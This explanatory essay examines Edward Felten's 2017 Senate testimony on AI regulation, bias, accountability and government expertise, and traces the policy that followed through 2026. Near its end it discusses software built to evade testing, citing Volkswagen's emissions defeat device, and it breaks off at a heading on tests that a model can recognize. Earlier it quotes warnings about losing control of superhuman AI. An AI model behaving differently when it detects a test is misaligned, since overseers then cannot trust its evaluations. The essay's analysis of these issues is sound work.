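# Edward Felten's 2017 Senate testimony on AI regulation, accountability and government expertise

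## Who was Edward Felten, and what was the Senate hearing about?

On 12 December 2017, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before a subcommittee of the US Senate Commerce Committee. He had left the White House earlier that year, after leading the Obama administration's work on AI. Felten told the senators that AI needed no special regulations, because agencies that already regulated fields such as road vehicles or aviation could adapt their existing rules. He also proposed a way to hold automated decisions to account that did not depend on publishing a system's code, and he asked for more technical expertise in government.

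### From computer security to the White House

Felten joined the Princeton faculty in 1993 and became known for his work in computer security, largely by taking apart products, to their makers' displeasure. He testified for the government in its antitrust case against Microsoft, where he demonstrated a program that disabled the Internet Explorer browser in Windows. Microsoft's lawyers had said no one could remove the browser without damaging the operating system, and they replied that Felten had only hidden it. In 2000 a music-industry consortium invited the public to try to remove the digital watermarks from its audio files. Felten's team succeeded within three weeks, according to the consortium's automated judging system, but withdrew a conference paper on the method after receiving a letter warning of legal action. They presented the work later in 2001. In 2006 he and two graduate students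 showed that malicious software on a Diebold voting machine could steal votes and alter the machine's logs to hide the theft.

Felten told the Senate that disclosing a system's code and data was useful but far from enough to make its operators accountable. Software companies often say something similar, because they have an interest in keeping their code and data private. But Felten had spent much of his career fighting companies for the freedom to examine their products and publish what he found.

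Felten's first full-time government post was at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraudulent, deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC named him its first chief technologist in November 2010, and he served into 2012, advising on issues including privacy and computer security. He then returned to Princeton until May 2015, when *White House Names Dr. Ed Felten as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer* (Macgillivray and Smith, 2015) announced his next appointment. He held that job in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and works with agencies on science and technology.

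Cybersecurity was pressing when Felten arrived because the government had just discovered that intruders had broken into the office that keeps its personnel and security-clearance records. But he recalled in an April interview, Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), that he had probably spent the most time on AI and less on cybersecurity than he would have guessed beforehand. He called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative. The work included public workshops, briefings for officials, a new group to coordinate AI policy across agencies, and two public reports in the fall of 2016.

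Felten said three things had prompted the effort. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on. Researchers were reporting success at tasks, such as image recognition, that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years earlier. Public figures including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that people might one day build a machine of superhuman intelligence and lose control of it. Felten and his colleagues concluded that AI ranked with the internet and mobile computing as a transformative technology, though it was "not a mature technology by any means".

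When the administration ended, Felten returned to Princeton to direct its Center for Information Technology Policy, which he had founded. He told the interviewer that he planned to study how to protect accountability and fairness when AI makes decisions about people, and he urged computer scientists to develop "a culture of government service". He raised both concerns in his testimony eight months later.

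Felten retired from Princeton in July 2021 and became co-founder and chief scientist of the blockchain company Offchain Labs, according to Princeton CITP's *Ed Felten*. He also sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The Trump administration fired him in January 2025, and a district judge ruled the firing unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

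### The hearing

The hearing's full title was "Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence". (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.) It took place before the Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii was the ranking member, meaning the senior Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's public notice, *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), listed three topics: the benefits of AI in the digital economy, the development of the algorithms behind AI, and the practices that would ensure its proper use. The committee added Felten to the witness list on 5 December, a week before the hearing.

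The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), shows that Wicker and Schatz wanted different things from the hearing. Wicker began with what AI could do for the US economy, and how responsible design and deployment could attract investment and keep the country in the lead. He also listed concerns, including unrepresentative data, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. He treated them mainly as matters of consumer trust, which companies would need if people were to adopt the technology.

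Schatz began with the harms of AI, saying that it could reach conclusions without showing its reasoning and that some algorithms were already known to discriminate against minority groups. He found it "hard to believe that there is no AI policy at the Federal level". He thought the government should not buy or use a system it could not explain, especially one that made decisions about citizens' lives. He announced that he would introduce a bill for an independent federal commission on AI. The commission would advise and coordinate the 16 or more agencies that already governed AI's use, and take on ethical questions that the law left unclear. In one of his examples, an employer may not ask a job applicant about religion or marital status, but may be able to use software that infers both from social media.

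Schatz thought some statutes, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, were too old to serve as a foundation for AI, but he said many existing laws worked "just fine" and did not call for a new body of AI law. He was closer to Felten than their opening remarks might suggest, since both started from the agencies and laws already in place. Schatz wanted a commission to help the agencies act together, and Felten would also tell the subcommittee that the agencies needed more coordination and advice.

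Five witnesses testified:

- Cindy Bethel, associate professor of computer science and engineering at Mississippi State University, whose projects included robots that scout a building before a police SWAT team enters.
- Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank on technology policy.
- Victoria Espinel, chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies.
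- Dario Gil, vice president at IBM for AI research and for IBM Q, the company's quantum computing program.
- Edward Felten, listed as Robert E. Kahn Professor of Computer Science and Public Affairs at Princeton.

The panel was unlikely to make much of a case for tight regulation. Bethel asked for "a light regulatory touch", Castro wanted less policing and more sandboxes (settings in which companies can test products under relaxed rules), and Espinel warned against any law that would force companies to hand their algorithms to the government. When Wicker asked whether anyone disagreed with Felten's view that AI needed no special regulations, Castro was the only other witness to reply, and he mostly agreed. The pressure on Felten came from the senators, whose questions went well beyond regulation to farm data, software that buys up popular toys before Christmas, smart baby monitors and autonomous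 weapons.

Congress was still new to the subject. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the witnesses that his own subcommittee had held the first congressional hearing on AI "a little over a year ago". The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, described that November 2016 hearing in *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. At the time, Cruz said only that he thought it was the first. The witnesses, who included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, pressed above all for federal funding for basic research. Cruz also asked them about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Thirteen months later he asked Felten's panel when Skynet would go online, and Felten replied, "Hopefully never".

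### Three versions of the testimony

The official record contains Felten's five-minute oral statement (pages 32 to 34) and the fuller written testimony he filed with the committee (pages 34 to 37). It also contains his written answers (pages 102 to 106) to questions that four Democratic senators (Amy Klobuchar, Tom Udall, Gary Peters and Maggie Hassan) sent after the hearing. He also took questions during the hearing, and those exchanges appear between the written testimony and the appendix.

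Felten's oral statement, written testimony and written answers overlap a good deal, but they differ in places. In the oral statement, he said there was no need for special regulations just for AI "at this time". The written testimony omits the time limit, which makes the claim considerably stronger. It also spends several paragraphs on his accountability proposal, whereas the oral statement has a single sentence about connecting AI with the human institutions that will govern it. He went further on expertise in the oral statement, calling for "new structures and new policies" to strengthen technical knowledge across government, while the written testimony pointed to bodies that already existed. He discussed formal guidelines on which tasks people should hand over to algorithms only in the written answers. He thought it was too early for those, and wanted industry and other interested groups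 to draw up informal ones together.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the agencies

Much of the testimony depends on the distinction between narrow and general AI. *Digital Decision-Making* (Felten, 2017) defines narrow AI as the use of a set of technical methods to build a solution for one application or a narrow range of applications. General AI would be a single artificial brain that could take on any cognitive challenge and be as adaptable and flexible as human intelligence. Felten wrote that narrow AI had produced the greatest progress and that there was "no clear technical path" to general AI. He concluded that policy should concentrate on narrow AI "for at least the next decade".

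Felten concluded that if AI is a collection of separate tools, machines will pass human performance on one task and then another, rather than overtaking people at a single moment, and may trail on some tasks for a long time. Experts will also have to put significant effort into fitting the methods to each new use. He called a system built this way "an alien intelligence", if it was an intelligence at all, and said it may handle very complicated cases well and then fail on one that looks easy to a person.

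Two senators pressed him on the distinction between narrow and general AI. Jerry Moran of Kansas asked whether general AI was closer to a James Bond film than to present reality. Felten agreed that it was, for the time being. He would not rule out general AI in the far future, but said narrow AI "should be setting the agenda". He gave Cruz a second argument, which does not depend on any forecast. He said present-day risks were "baby versions" of those that general AI would bring, so the policies that made sense for today's systems were also the right way to prepare for later ones.

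Besides OSTP, three agencies recur in his examples. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets and enforces safety standards for road vehicles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation, including commercial drones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops technical standards and guidance, which companies mostly adopt voluntarily.

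### His position in brief

Felten thought that AI was already bringing large benefits in fields such as medicine and transport, and that the United States led the world in it but could lose the lead. He wanted more public money for research, better computing education in schools, and policies that would keep attracting foreign experts. He acknowledged that AI could threaten safety, make biased decisions and, like any complex new technology, have unforeseen consequences. He said that existing rules were protecting the public in fields the government already regulated, and that regulators need only consider whether and how to adjust those rules for AI. He thought developers should state which safety, fairness or compliance properties their systems have and support those claims with evidence, and that agencies needed more technical advice to do their part. He argued that trying to stop or substantially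 slow AI would be counterproductive, since other countries would develop it anyway, so the United States should leave the brakes alone and "reach for the accelerator and the steering wheel". His written testimony added that industry and researchers should steer AI in directions that protect safety, fairness and accountability.

"Sector-specific oversight" is a fair summary of this view, but the phrase is not Felten's. The closest he came was a passing mention of "sectoral regulation" in a reply to Wicker. He proposed that existing agencies adapt existing rules, and he did not ask for a new regulatory regime, whether divided by sector or not. In the same reply, he said that agencies should sometimes create new regulatory structures, but his example was the FAA's effort to write rules that would let companies fly drones more widely.

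## Why did Felten say AI needed no special regulations?

Felten gave regulation only three paragraphs of his written testimony, and his argument there depends on his view of AI as a set of techniques that experts adapt to one task at a time. Software that steers a car and software that approves a loan may share some of those techniques, but they fail in different ways and hurt different people, and different agencies already regulate the results. The risk therefore comes from the specific use, and the public already has some protection from it. Regulators only need to ask whether AI has changed practice in their field enough that the rules need adjusting. For example, a limit on exhaust fumes can stay the same when software drives the car, but a rule that assumes a driver's foot on the brake pedal has to change.

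He held this position before he left the White House. He co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In it, the council advised policymakers to start by asking whether the existing rules that covered a risk were adequate or needed adapting. It also wanted regulators to count the risks that AI reduces as well as those it adds. If a new requirement might raise costs or delay a useful product, they should look for a cheaper one that kept the product as safe and the market as fair.

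The council found AI hard to define, partly because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably. This is another reason to be wary of AI-specific regulation (rules that apply to a system because it is AI), although the council did not present it as one. Such rules would have to specify what counts as AI, which a law about cars would not need to do.

The White House had also invited public comments and received 161 responses. Most respondents thought it would be a mistake to impose sweeping rules on AI "at this time". Felten used that phrase in his oral statement but not in the written version. It probably reflects what he thought. In his written answer to Senator Hassan, he said it was too early for formal guidelines because "not enough is known about how best to address these problems". This reason for waiting gets weaker as people learn more.

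In PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), published a few months before the hearing, Felten said it made more sense for agencies to set a performance standard than to dictate which technology a company should use. The article compared this to the rules for car bumpers. The government requires a bumper to survive a crash at a given speed and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Such a rule can remain in use through several generations of technology.

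Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told PBS there was "no possible way to have some omnibus AI law". He wanted to look instead for the assumptions in law and policy that AI had broken. Calo's question is similar to Felten's but broader, because AI may break an assumption in an area that no agency oversees.

### The exchange with Wicker

When Wicker invited the panel to disagree with Felten, Castro said that American competitiveness depended most on how fast US industries adopted AI compared with those of other countries. Wicker then asked whether Castro agreed with Felten "that regulations may actually impede our development of AI", which Felten had not said. Castro replied that AI-specific regulation was probably misguided in most cases, and that people should first ask why a problem was happening and whether humans caused it too.

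Wicker asked whether he had mischaracterized Felten's position. "No, you have not," Felten said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Felten thereby accepted a broader claim than the one he had prepared, but he then qualified it by discussing new rules for drones. Companies needed the FAA's authority to fly drones commercially, so a new rule could allow flights that the old ones prevented. In his written testimony, he complained that the government was moving too slowly on such rules.

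Schatz joined in, objecting mainly to Castro, but Cindy Bethel, who had asked for a light regulatory touch, did not. Schatz did not think the country should race ahead in every sector whatever the consequences, and he called the use of AI in policing and criminal justice "extremely tricky". But he said that nobody in the Senate was talking about European-style regulation.

Castro later told Cruz that the biggest opportunities for AI were in regulated industries such as finance, whose regulators were not necessarily prepared for it and might lack the skills. This was awkward for Felten's plan, which relied on those same regulators to notice what AI had changed and rewrite their rules accordingly. Felten knew this, which is why he also asked for more expertise.

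### Did adapting the old rules work?

Felten offered two examples of agencies that were already doing what he recommended. Nine years later, they give his argument a fair test.

In September 2016 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, published a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The National Science and Technology Council described the policy as having four parts. It gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment to work through before putting automated vehicles on the road, and gave states a model policy that separated their responsibilities from federal ones. It also analyzed how NHTSA could use its existing powers, such as by interpreting old rules flexibly, exempting unusual designs or recalling unsafe cars, and discussed new powers NHTSA might seek. The Trump administration replaced the policy with new voluntary guidance a year later. Felten correctly credited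 both administrations with clarifying how existing safety rules applied, but neither had set a binding standard for how well a car must drive itself.

Such a standard is hard to write. American drivers kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles they travel, so a self-driving car has to handle a great many rare situations to be as safe as they are. The task also can't be described briefly. The council pointed out that a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, although the traffic laws forbid it.

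A laboratory can test a bumper by crashing it, but Bryant Walker Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that directly establishing the safety of an automated driving system takes "literally millions of miles of real-world experience". Smith thinks the best substitute is to judge whether the company behind the system is trustworthy. He cited Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car struck a pedestrian in 2023 after a human driver had hit her. Cruise showed regulators a video of the first collision but did not mention that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet. So the performance standards Felten favored are hardest to write for the driving system, the part of the car that AI has changed most.

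AI also complicated the division of responsibility between federal and state governments. In the United States, NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and the states license drivers. When the driver is a company's software, it is unclear who should regulate it, and Smith asked whether a state could require the company to hold something like a driving license. Federal standards also apply mainly to vehicles when they are first sold, but self-driving vehicles may stay on the road for decades, and Smith thought they needed oversight for all of that time.

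NHTSA has adapted some of its rules. In 2022, for instance, it amended its crash-protection standards to cover vehicles built without a steering wheel. By February 2026 Waymo was operating in several states, and Smith called the American industry "flourishing". But in a question to Smith that month, Senator Klobuchar said that "almost no federal guardrails" were in place. States had set rules of their own, and the House was considering a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would restrict what states could do and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use).

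Smith opposed the restrictions on states and urged Congress to give the Department of Transportation direction and resources instead. He also said that NHTSA already had the authority to change its standards so that unusual vehicles would not need exemptions. If Smith is right, Felten was correct that the agency had much of the power it needed, but too optimistic about how soon the agency would use that power.

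The FAA had gone further by 2017. Its rule for small drones, Part 107, took effect in August 2016 and authorized widespread commercial flights for the first time, under strict conditions. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds and stay at or below 400 feet, and it could fly only in daylight, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as it gathered evidence of safe operation. This suited Felten's approach well, because the agency could start with a cautious permission and widen it. But the FAA did not allow routine flights at night or over people until 2021, and it did not propose general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight until August 2025.

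Drones are also a weaker example of AI regulation than they seem. Part 107 required a licensed person to control every drone flown under it, and in 2016 the FAA had not announced a clear path to rules for fully autonomous flight. The agency had shown it could accommodate a new kind of aircraft, but it had not yet had to decide how far to rely on software to make decisions in flight.

### The forecast about narrow AI

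Felten's view of regulation also depended on his forecast about narrow AI. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, that forecast covered a decade, which runs to the end of 2027. The forecast was cautious by the standards of the time. In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

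Felten told Moran that general AI was "not close", but that policymakers should stay alert to the possibility. Cruz quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and leave humans behind. Felten replied that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most skeptical of such scenarios. Dario Gil of IBM agreed, but added that when scientists say something is more than 20 years away, that is code for "we just don't know".

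The council had asked researchers how the government might recognize that general AI was approaching. Some said to look for a single method that could do work that used to require several. Others pointed to transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The report's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

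Developers now routinely train general-purpose models that other people use for many tasks in many sectors. The same model can translate, write the Russian poem, summarize a contract and debug a program, so nobody has to build a new system for each job. People still disagree about whether this counts as general AI in Felten's sense, as adaptable as a human on any cognitive task, and the decade he spoke of has a year left. But his argument about regulation also depended on developers building each system for a particular use, so that its purpose would be settled by the time it came under an agency's jurisdiction, and that stopped being true well before the decade was up.

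Felten also told Cruz that present risks were "baby versions" of later ones and that the same policies suited both. The council had similarly argued that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding research on the longer term.

The first half of this has held up fairly well. The council listed cybersecurity among the present risks in 2016, and ten years later it was the danger that led the Trump administration to act on the most advanced models. The second half has held up less well, because rules for cars, drones or banks could not have helped the government decide what to do about a model that might help attackers find flaws in almost any software. But agencies with the expertise Felten asked for might have been readier to work out a response.

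### Uses that no agency regulates

The most serious objection to Felten's argument is that his conclusion is broader than the reason he gave for it. In his written testimony, he said existing rules protected the public "where AI is used in sectors or activities that are already regulated", but he concluded that there was no need for special regulations for AI in general. He did not explain what should happen in sectors or activities that were not already regulated.

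PBS gave several other examples. Half of American adults were in a face recognition network used by law enforcement, and such networks were broadly unregulated. Amazon had offered same-day delivery all around Boston's lower-income Roxbury neighborhood, but not in Roxbury itself. Facebook had experimented on its users' moods by changing the tone of the posts in their newsfeeds.

The word "activities" narrows the gap somewhat, because some laws apply to an activity in every industry. One is the ban on discrimination in hiring. Another, which Felten mentioned to Senator Markey, is the requirement of parental consent for certain uses of children's data. The police example is still hard to fit into his scheme. In a letter to the committee, the privacy group EPIC called on Congress to regulate AI, and Elon Musk had told state governors that summer not to wait for harm before regulating it.

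General-purpose models strengthen the objection. If a bank, a hospital and a school all build on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all three at once. Each regulator sees the part of the problem in its own sector, and none is responsible for the developer. Felten recognized this kind of danger in one field, autonomous weapons. When Schatz asked about them, Felten said the country needed a policy set "at the highest levels", because separate decisions by each contractor and procurement officer would be uncoordinated. For much the same reason, Schatz had proposed a commission to coordinate the agencies.

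Defenders of sectoral regulation can reply that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. People may use the same model to write a birthday poem and to recommend a drug dose, and only the second use calls for much scrutiny. The medical regulator already knows what evidence to ask for and how much error patients can tolerate, while a general AI agency would have to learn this from the beginning. The council's work on transport supports the point. Commercial aviation already had a system for sharing incident reports and the car industry had nothing comparable, so the two needed different remedies even though both were adding AI to vehicles.

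This reply is persuasive for banks, hospitals and carmakers, which are easy to find and have to answer to a regulator. It does not help much with a criminal who uses a model to break into a computer network. Hacking is already illegal, but no agency supervises hackers in advance, and the damage may be done before anyone can enforce the law. Prevention depends mainly on what the developer does before releasing the model.

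### What the government did in 2026

The federal government intervened at that point. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerned the most capable models, known as frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that the order encouraged but did not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models, and that it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

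Accounts differ slightly on the timing of the government's access. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported access up to 30 days before wider release. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) reported access up to 30 days before the developer shared the model with other trusted partners.

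The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), which warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Felten had given a similar reason in 2017 for not slowing AI down.

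Critics with different politics concluded that the government was now licensing AI models in practice. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) said that the framework was voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly completed the framework in early August, but it was still secret in mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

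These measures are specific to AI in a way Felten thought unnecessary in 2017, since they apply to a model because of what it can do, before anyone has put it to a particular use. But the government took them without passing a new AI law. The Commerce Department, an existing agency, used a power it already had. This formally resembles Felten's advice to adapt old rules, but his examples were agencies that published their policies and explained how companies could comply. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticized the administration for relying on broad executive discretion, and *Trump's shadow AI policy*, from Axios, described a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

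States have taken the more conventional approach of passing laws. New York and California have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026, members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws.

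## How did he propose to hold automated decisions to account?

Felten wanted the people who run an AI system to state which properties it has and to support this with evidence that others could check. His proposal grew out of a discussion of bias, the subject of much of the criticism of AI at the time. His written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee gave three causes of bias. A system that learns to imitate past human decisions is likely to imitate their bias too. A system that learns mostly from one group's data may serve that group at the expense of others. Even with ideal data, statistical effects can favor larger groups over smaller ones.

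Felten did not explain how ideal data could lead to bias, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose gaps in employment predict missed loan payments for 90 percent of applicants, but not for the other 10 percent, who do seasonal work. A system that must apply one rule to everyone will make the fewest mistakes by penalizing the gaps. The seasonal workers will then get worse decisions, even though every record in the data is accurate.

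In his oral statement, Felten said there were "technical ways to eliminate bias". In his written testimony he claimed only that it could be prevented and mitigated, which is easier to defend. In both he pointed out that the alternative to AI is usually a person, who may also be biased. He later told Senator Hassan that an organization should not demand perfection of an AI system, but should understand the consequences well enough to conclude "with justified confidence" that the switch from human judgment is an improvement.

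### Reweighting the data

Senator Udall asked what specific steps would reduce bias in datasets. Felten answered that developers should make their data representative of the population where they can. Otherwise, they should note the deficiencies and try to correct for them, for example by giving more weight to records from an underrepresented group.

Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the data. Dividing the first figure by the second gives each member of the group a weight of 3. Everyone else makes up 70 percent of the population and 90 percent of the data, so each of them gets a weight of about 0.78. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the group's 100 members then count as 300 and the other 900 people count as 700, which matches the population.

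Tripling the weight of each group member's record adds no new information. The dataset still describes only 100 members of the group, and if ten of them happen to be unusual, the system will treat them as thirty. The extra weight also doesn't help if the recorded answers are wrong. Suppose the data are a bank's past loan decisions, and its officers used to turn down reliable applicants from the group. Those refusals are the labels, the answers the system learns to reproduce, and the new weights make each unfair refusal count three times.

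Felten warned Udall that anyone using past human decisions as training data should consider the social and historical context of those decisions, look for bias in the system's output and use anti-bias techniques if possible. This is vaguer than his advice about weights, because correcting an unfair decision means working out what a fair officer would have decided.

Reweighting to match the population also leaves the larger group with more influence, since it still makes up 70 percent of the total. A developer could raise the smaller group's weight to 5 so that the two groups counted equally, but that would be a decision about fairness, which can't be made from the population figures alone.

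### "Program our way out"

Senator Schatz worried that AI would enshrine some of society's hardest problems in datasets, and said he was less persuaded than Felten seemed to be "that we can program our way out of that". He also asked whether it was fair for mostly white men to set up proprietary algorithms that the rest of society couldn't inspect. Felten agreed that the AI workforce lacked diversity and that technology could not be the entire solution to bias. He said technology could provide "the levers", but institutions had to be able to use them.

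Schatz then told Dario Gil of IBM, who had blamed bias on unrepresentative data, that data could be "empirically valid" and still do harm. His example was a police department that loads the locations of past crimes in a place like Ferguson, Missouri, into a predictive algorithm. Officers go where it directs them, find more crime there and add it to the data, and "it spins and spins". He thought this might make the bias more permanent than if individual sheriffs used their own judgment. If the vendor kept the algorithm secret, he asked, how would anyone know whether it used information the police were not allowed to use?

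Felten did not get a turn to respond to Schatz's example, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. The problem is hard to fix technically because the predictions keep coming true, so the algorithm would pass an accuracy test. A better test would estimate how much crime officers would have found on the streets they stopped patrolling. The police department has little reason to run that test unless a court, a city council or another institution requires it. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on programmers, but it is compatible with Felten's answer about levers.

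Five days after the hearing, the law professor Pauline Kim finished *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, an essay that made a similar objection to Felten's academic work. Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in "broader social processes" and not in the code.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kim was replying to *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), an article Felten wrote with six other computer scientists and lawyers. They challenged what they called the dominant view among legal scholars, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. They argued that disclosing source code was often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair.

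Felten gave the senators a short version of the argument, saying that code may contain valuable trade secrets and data may include private information about customers or employees. Even when a company can disclose everything, outsiders may be unable to understand or test a complex system that operates at a very large scale, and its own designers may struggle to do so. In 2014, for example, engineers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the web. It had gone unnoticed for two years, even though anyone could have read the code.

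Machine learning makes source code even less informative, because the code shows how the system learned, not the rule it learned from the data. Kroll and colleagues added that some rules have to stay partly secret to work. A tax agency that published its exact method of choosing whom to audit would help people cheat. And someone pulled aside by airport security may read the published rule and still wonder whether an official followed it or acted on a whim.

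Felten also appealed to computer science theory, writing that examining a system beforehand "cannot hope to reveal everything" it will do with real-world inputs. The classic result of this kind is Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no checker can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

If somebody had written such a checker, a programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as input. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops. So when Contrary receives its own text, it runs forever if the checker's answer is that it will finish, and finishes if the answer is that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can write one that is always right.

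In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every nontrivial property of what programs do. For instance, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever approve a loan to a child.

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written to be easy to check. For example, a program that adds up points for income and savings and compares the total with a threshold will always finish. The practical limit on checking such software is the number of possible cases. A form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each allows 100 billion billion different applications, and a computer that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years.

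The theorems also limit testing as much as they limit transparency, so they are an odd argument against transparency in particular. They better support designing systems so that people can check them, as Kroll and colleagues recommended. The article describes ways to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that an operator announced a set of rules and applied it consistently. One way is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, an agency publishes a short string of characters computed from its rule. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but it would no longer match if the agency changed the rule.

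Another tool, a zero-knowledge proof, can then show that the agency applied the rule correctly without revealing the rule. The paper describes how the State Department could use such methods in its diversity visa lottery, where applicants otherwise have to trust that the draw is fair. It also acknowledges that an agency could apply a bad rule consistently.

### The safety-engineering approach

Felten's proposal to the Senate was broader and less technical. He took it from safety engineering, and it has four parts, illustrated below with an invented bank.

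1. **State the property.** The bank uses software to decide on personal loans. It claims that among applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment records, approval rates for men and women will differ by no more than two percentage points.
2. **State the operating conditions.** The claim covers loans of up to $20,000 to salaried adults in five states where the bank has lent for years. It does not cover self-employed people or a severe recession.
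3. **Gather evidence.** Reviewers study the design and ask whether any input, such as occupation, is acting as a substitute for sex. Testers run 50,000 old applications through the software and compare the results. An automated tool confirms that the program never reads an applicant's first name.
4. **Monitor the system in use.** Every month the bank compares approval rates and checks whether new applicants still resemble those in the tests. If the gap exceeds two points, loan officers take over until engineers find the cause.

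A regulator could assess all of this without seeing the source code. Felten also thought the approach was practical because developers could use their existing quality-control tools.

But the bank chose which property to prove, and it could have promised only that the software would never read an applicant's sex. That is simple to prove, but it would still allow a large gap in approvals between men and women. The bank also lacks some of the evidence, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Daniel Castro, who also favored judging algorithms by their outcomes, noted in a written answer that companies can test for disparate impact (harm that falls more heavily on one group, whether intended or not) only if they have the data.

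Felten did not say who should choose the properties or how strong the evidence had to be. He admitted that the approach needed much more work before it was ready for routine use. He wrote that the main challenge was to connect the engineering with "management, oversight, and compliance", which would take officials with enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence.

### Publishing the tests

After the hearing, Senator Hassan asked whether there should be guidelines on which tasks were too important or sensitive for algorithms. One of her examples was YouTube Kids, whose algorithms had recently promoted unsuitable videos to young children. Felten thought formal guidelines were premature and suggested the Partnership on AI, which IBM helped found, as a possible place to work out informal ones. Cindy Bethel was firmer, saying that a human might need to check decisions that affected safety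 or life.

Felten told Hassan that organizations should experiment in a safe environment before replacing a human process with AI. They could then publish what testing and analysis they had done, so people could understand the reasons for the change and ask about any remaining concerns. A company with good reasons to keep the details of its system private could still describe how it had tested it and weighed the pros and cons.

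Publishing test results is a useful kind of openness, and it avoids most of Felten's objections to publishing code. But he did not propose requiring it, and the companies with the worst results would have the least reason to do it.

### EPIC's objection

EPIC, the privacy group that had called on Congress to regulate AI, wanted the law to require transparency. In a letter in the hearing record, it said claims that algorithms were too complex to explain were "not reassuring". EPIC quoted the White House's 2016 report, which Felten had helped to produce, on the need for AI systems to be "open, transparent, and understandable".

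Several of EPIC's examples concerned people who could not find out why a system had judged them as it did. States were using proprietary software in criminal cases. Open-government laws did not apply to the software, and defendants had no way to challenge it. US Customs and Border Protection assigned travelers secret risk assessments. A company rated young tennis players by a secret method, and the ratings affected their chances of a scholarship. Felten's approach offers these people little, because even with evidence that a system is fair across thousands of cases, a defendant would not know which facts raised their score or whether those facts were correct.

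EPIC also doubted that tests could replace transparency, because it was "almost trivial to design programs that evade testing". It cited Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test, so cars that passed in the laboratory polluted heavily on the road. This is a strong objection to relying on laboratory tests alone. But researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, which is close to Felten's recommendation of monitoring systems in use.

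### Tests that a model can recognize

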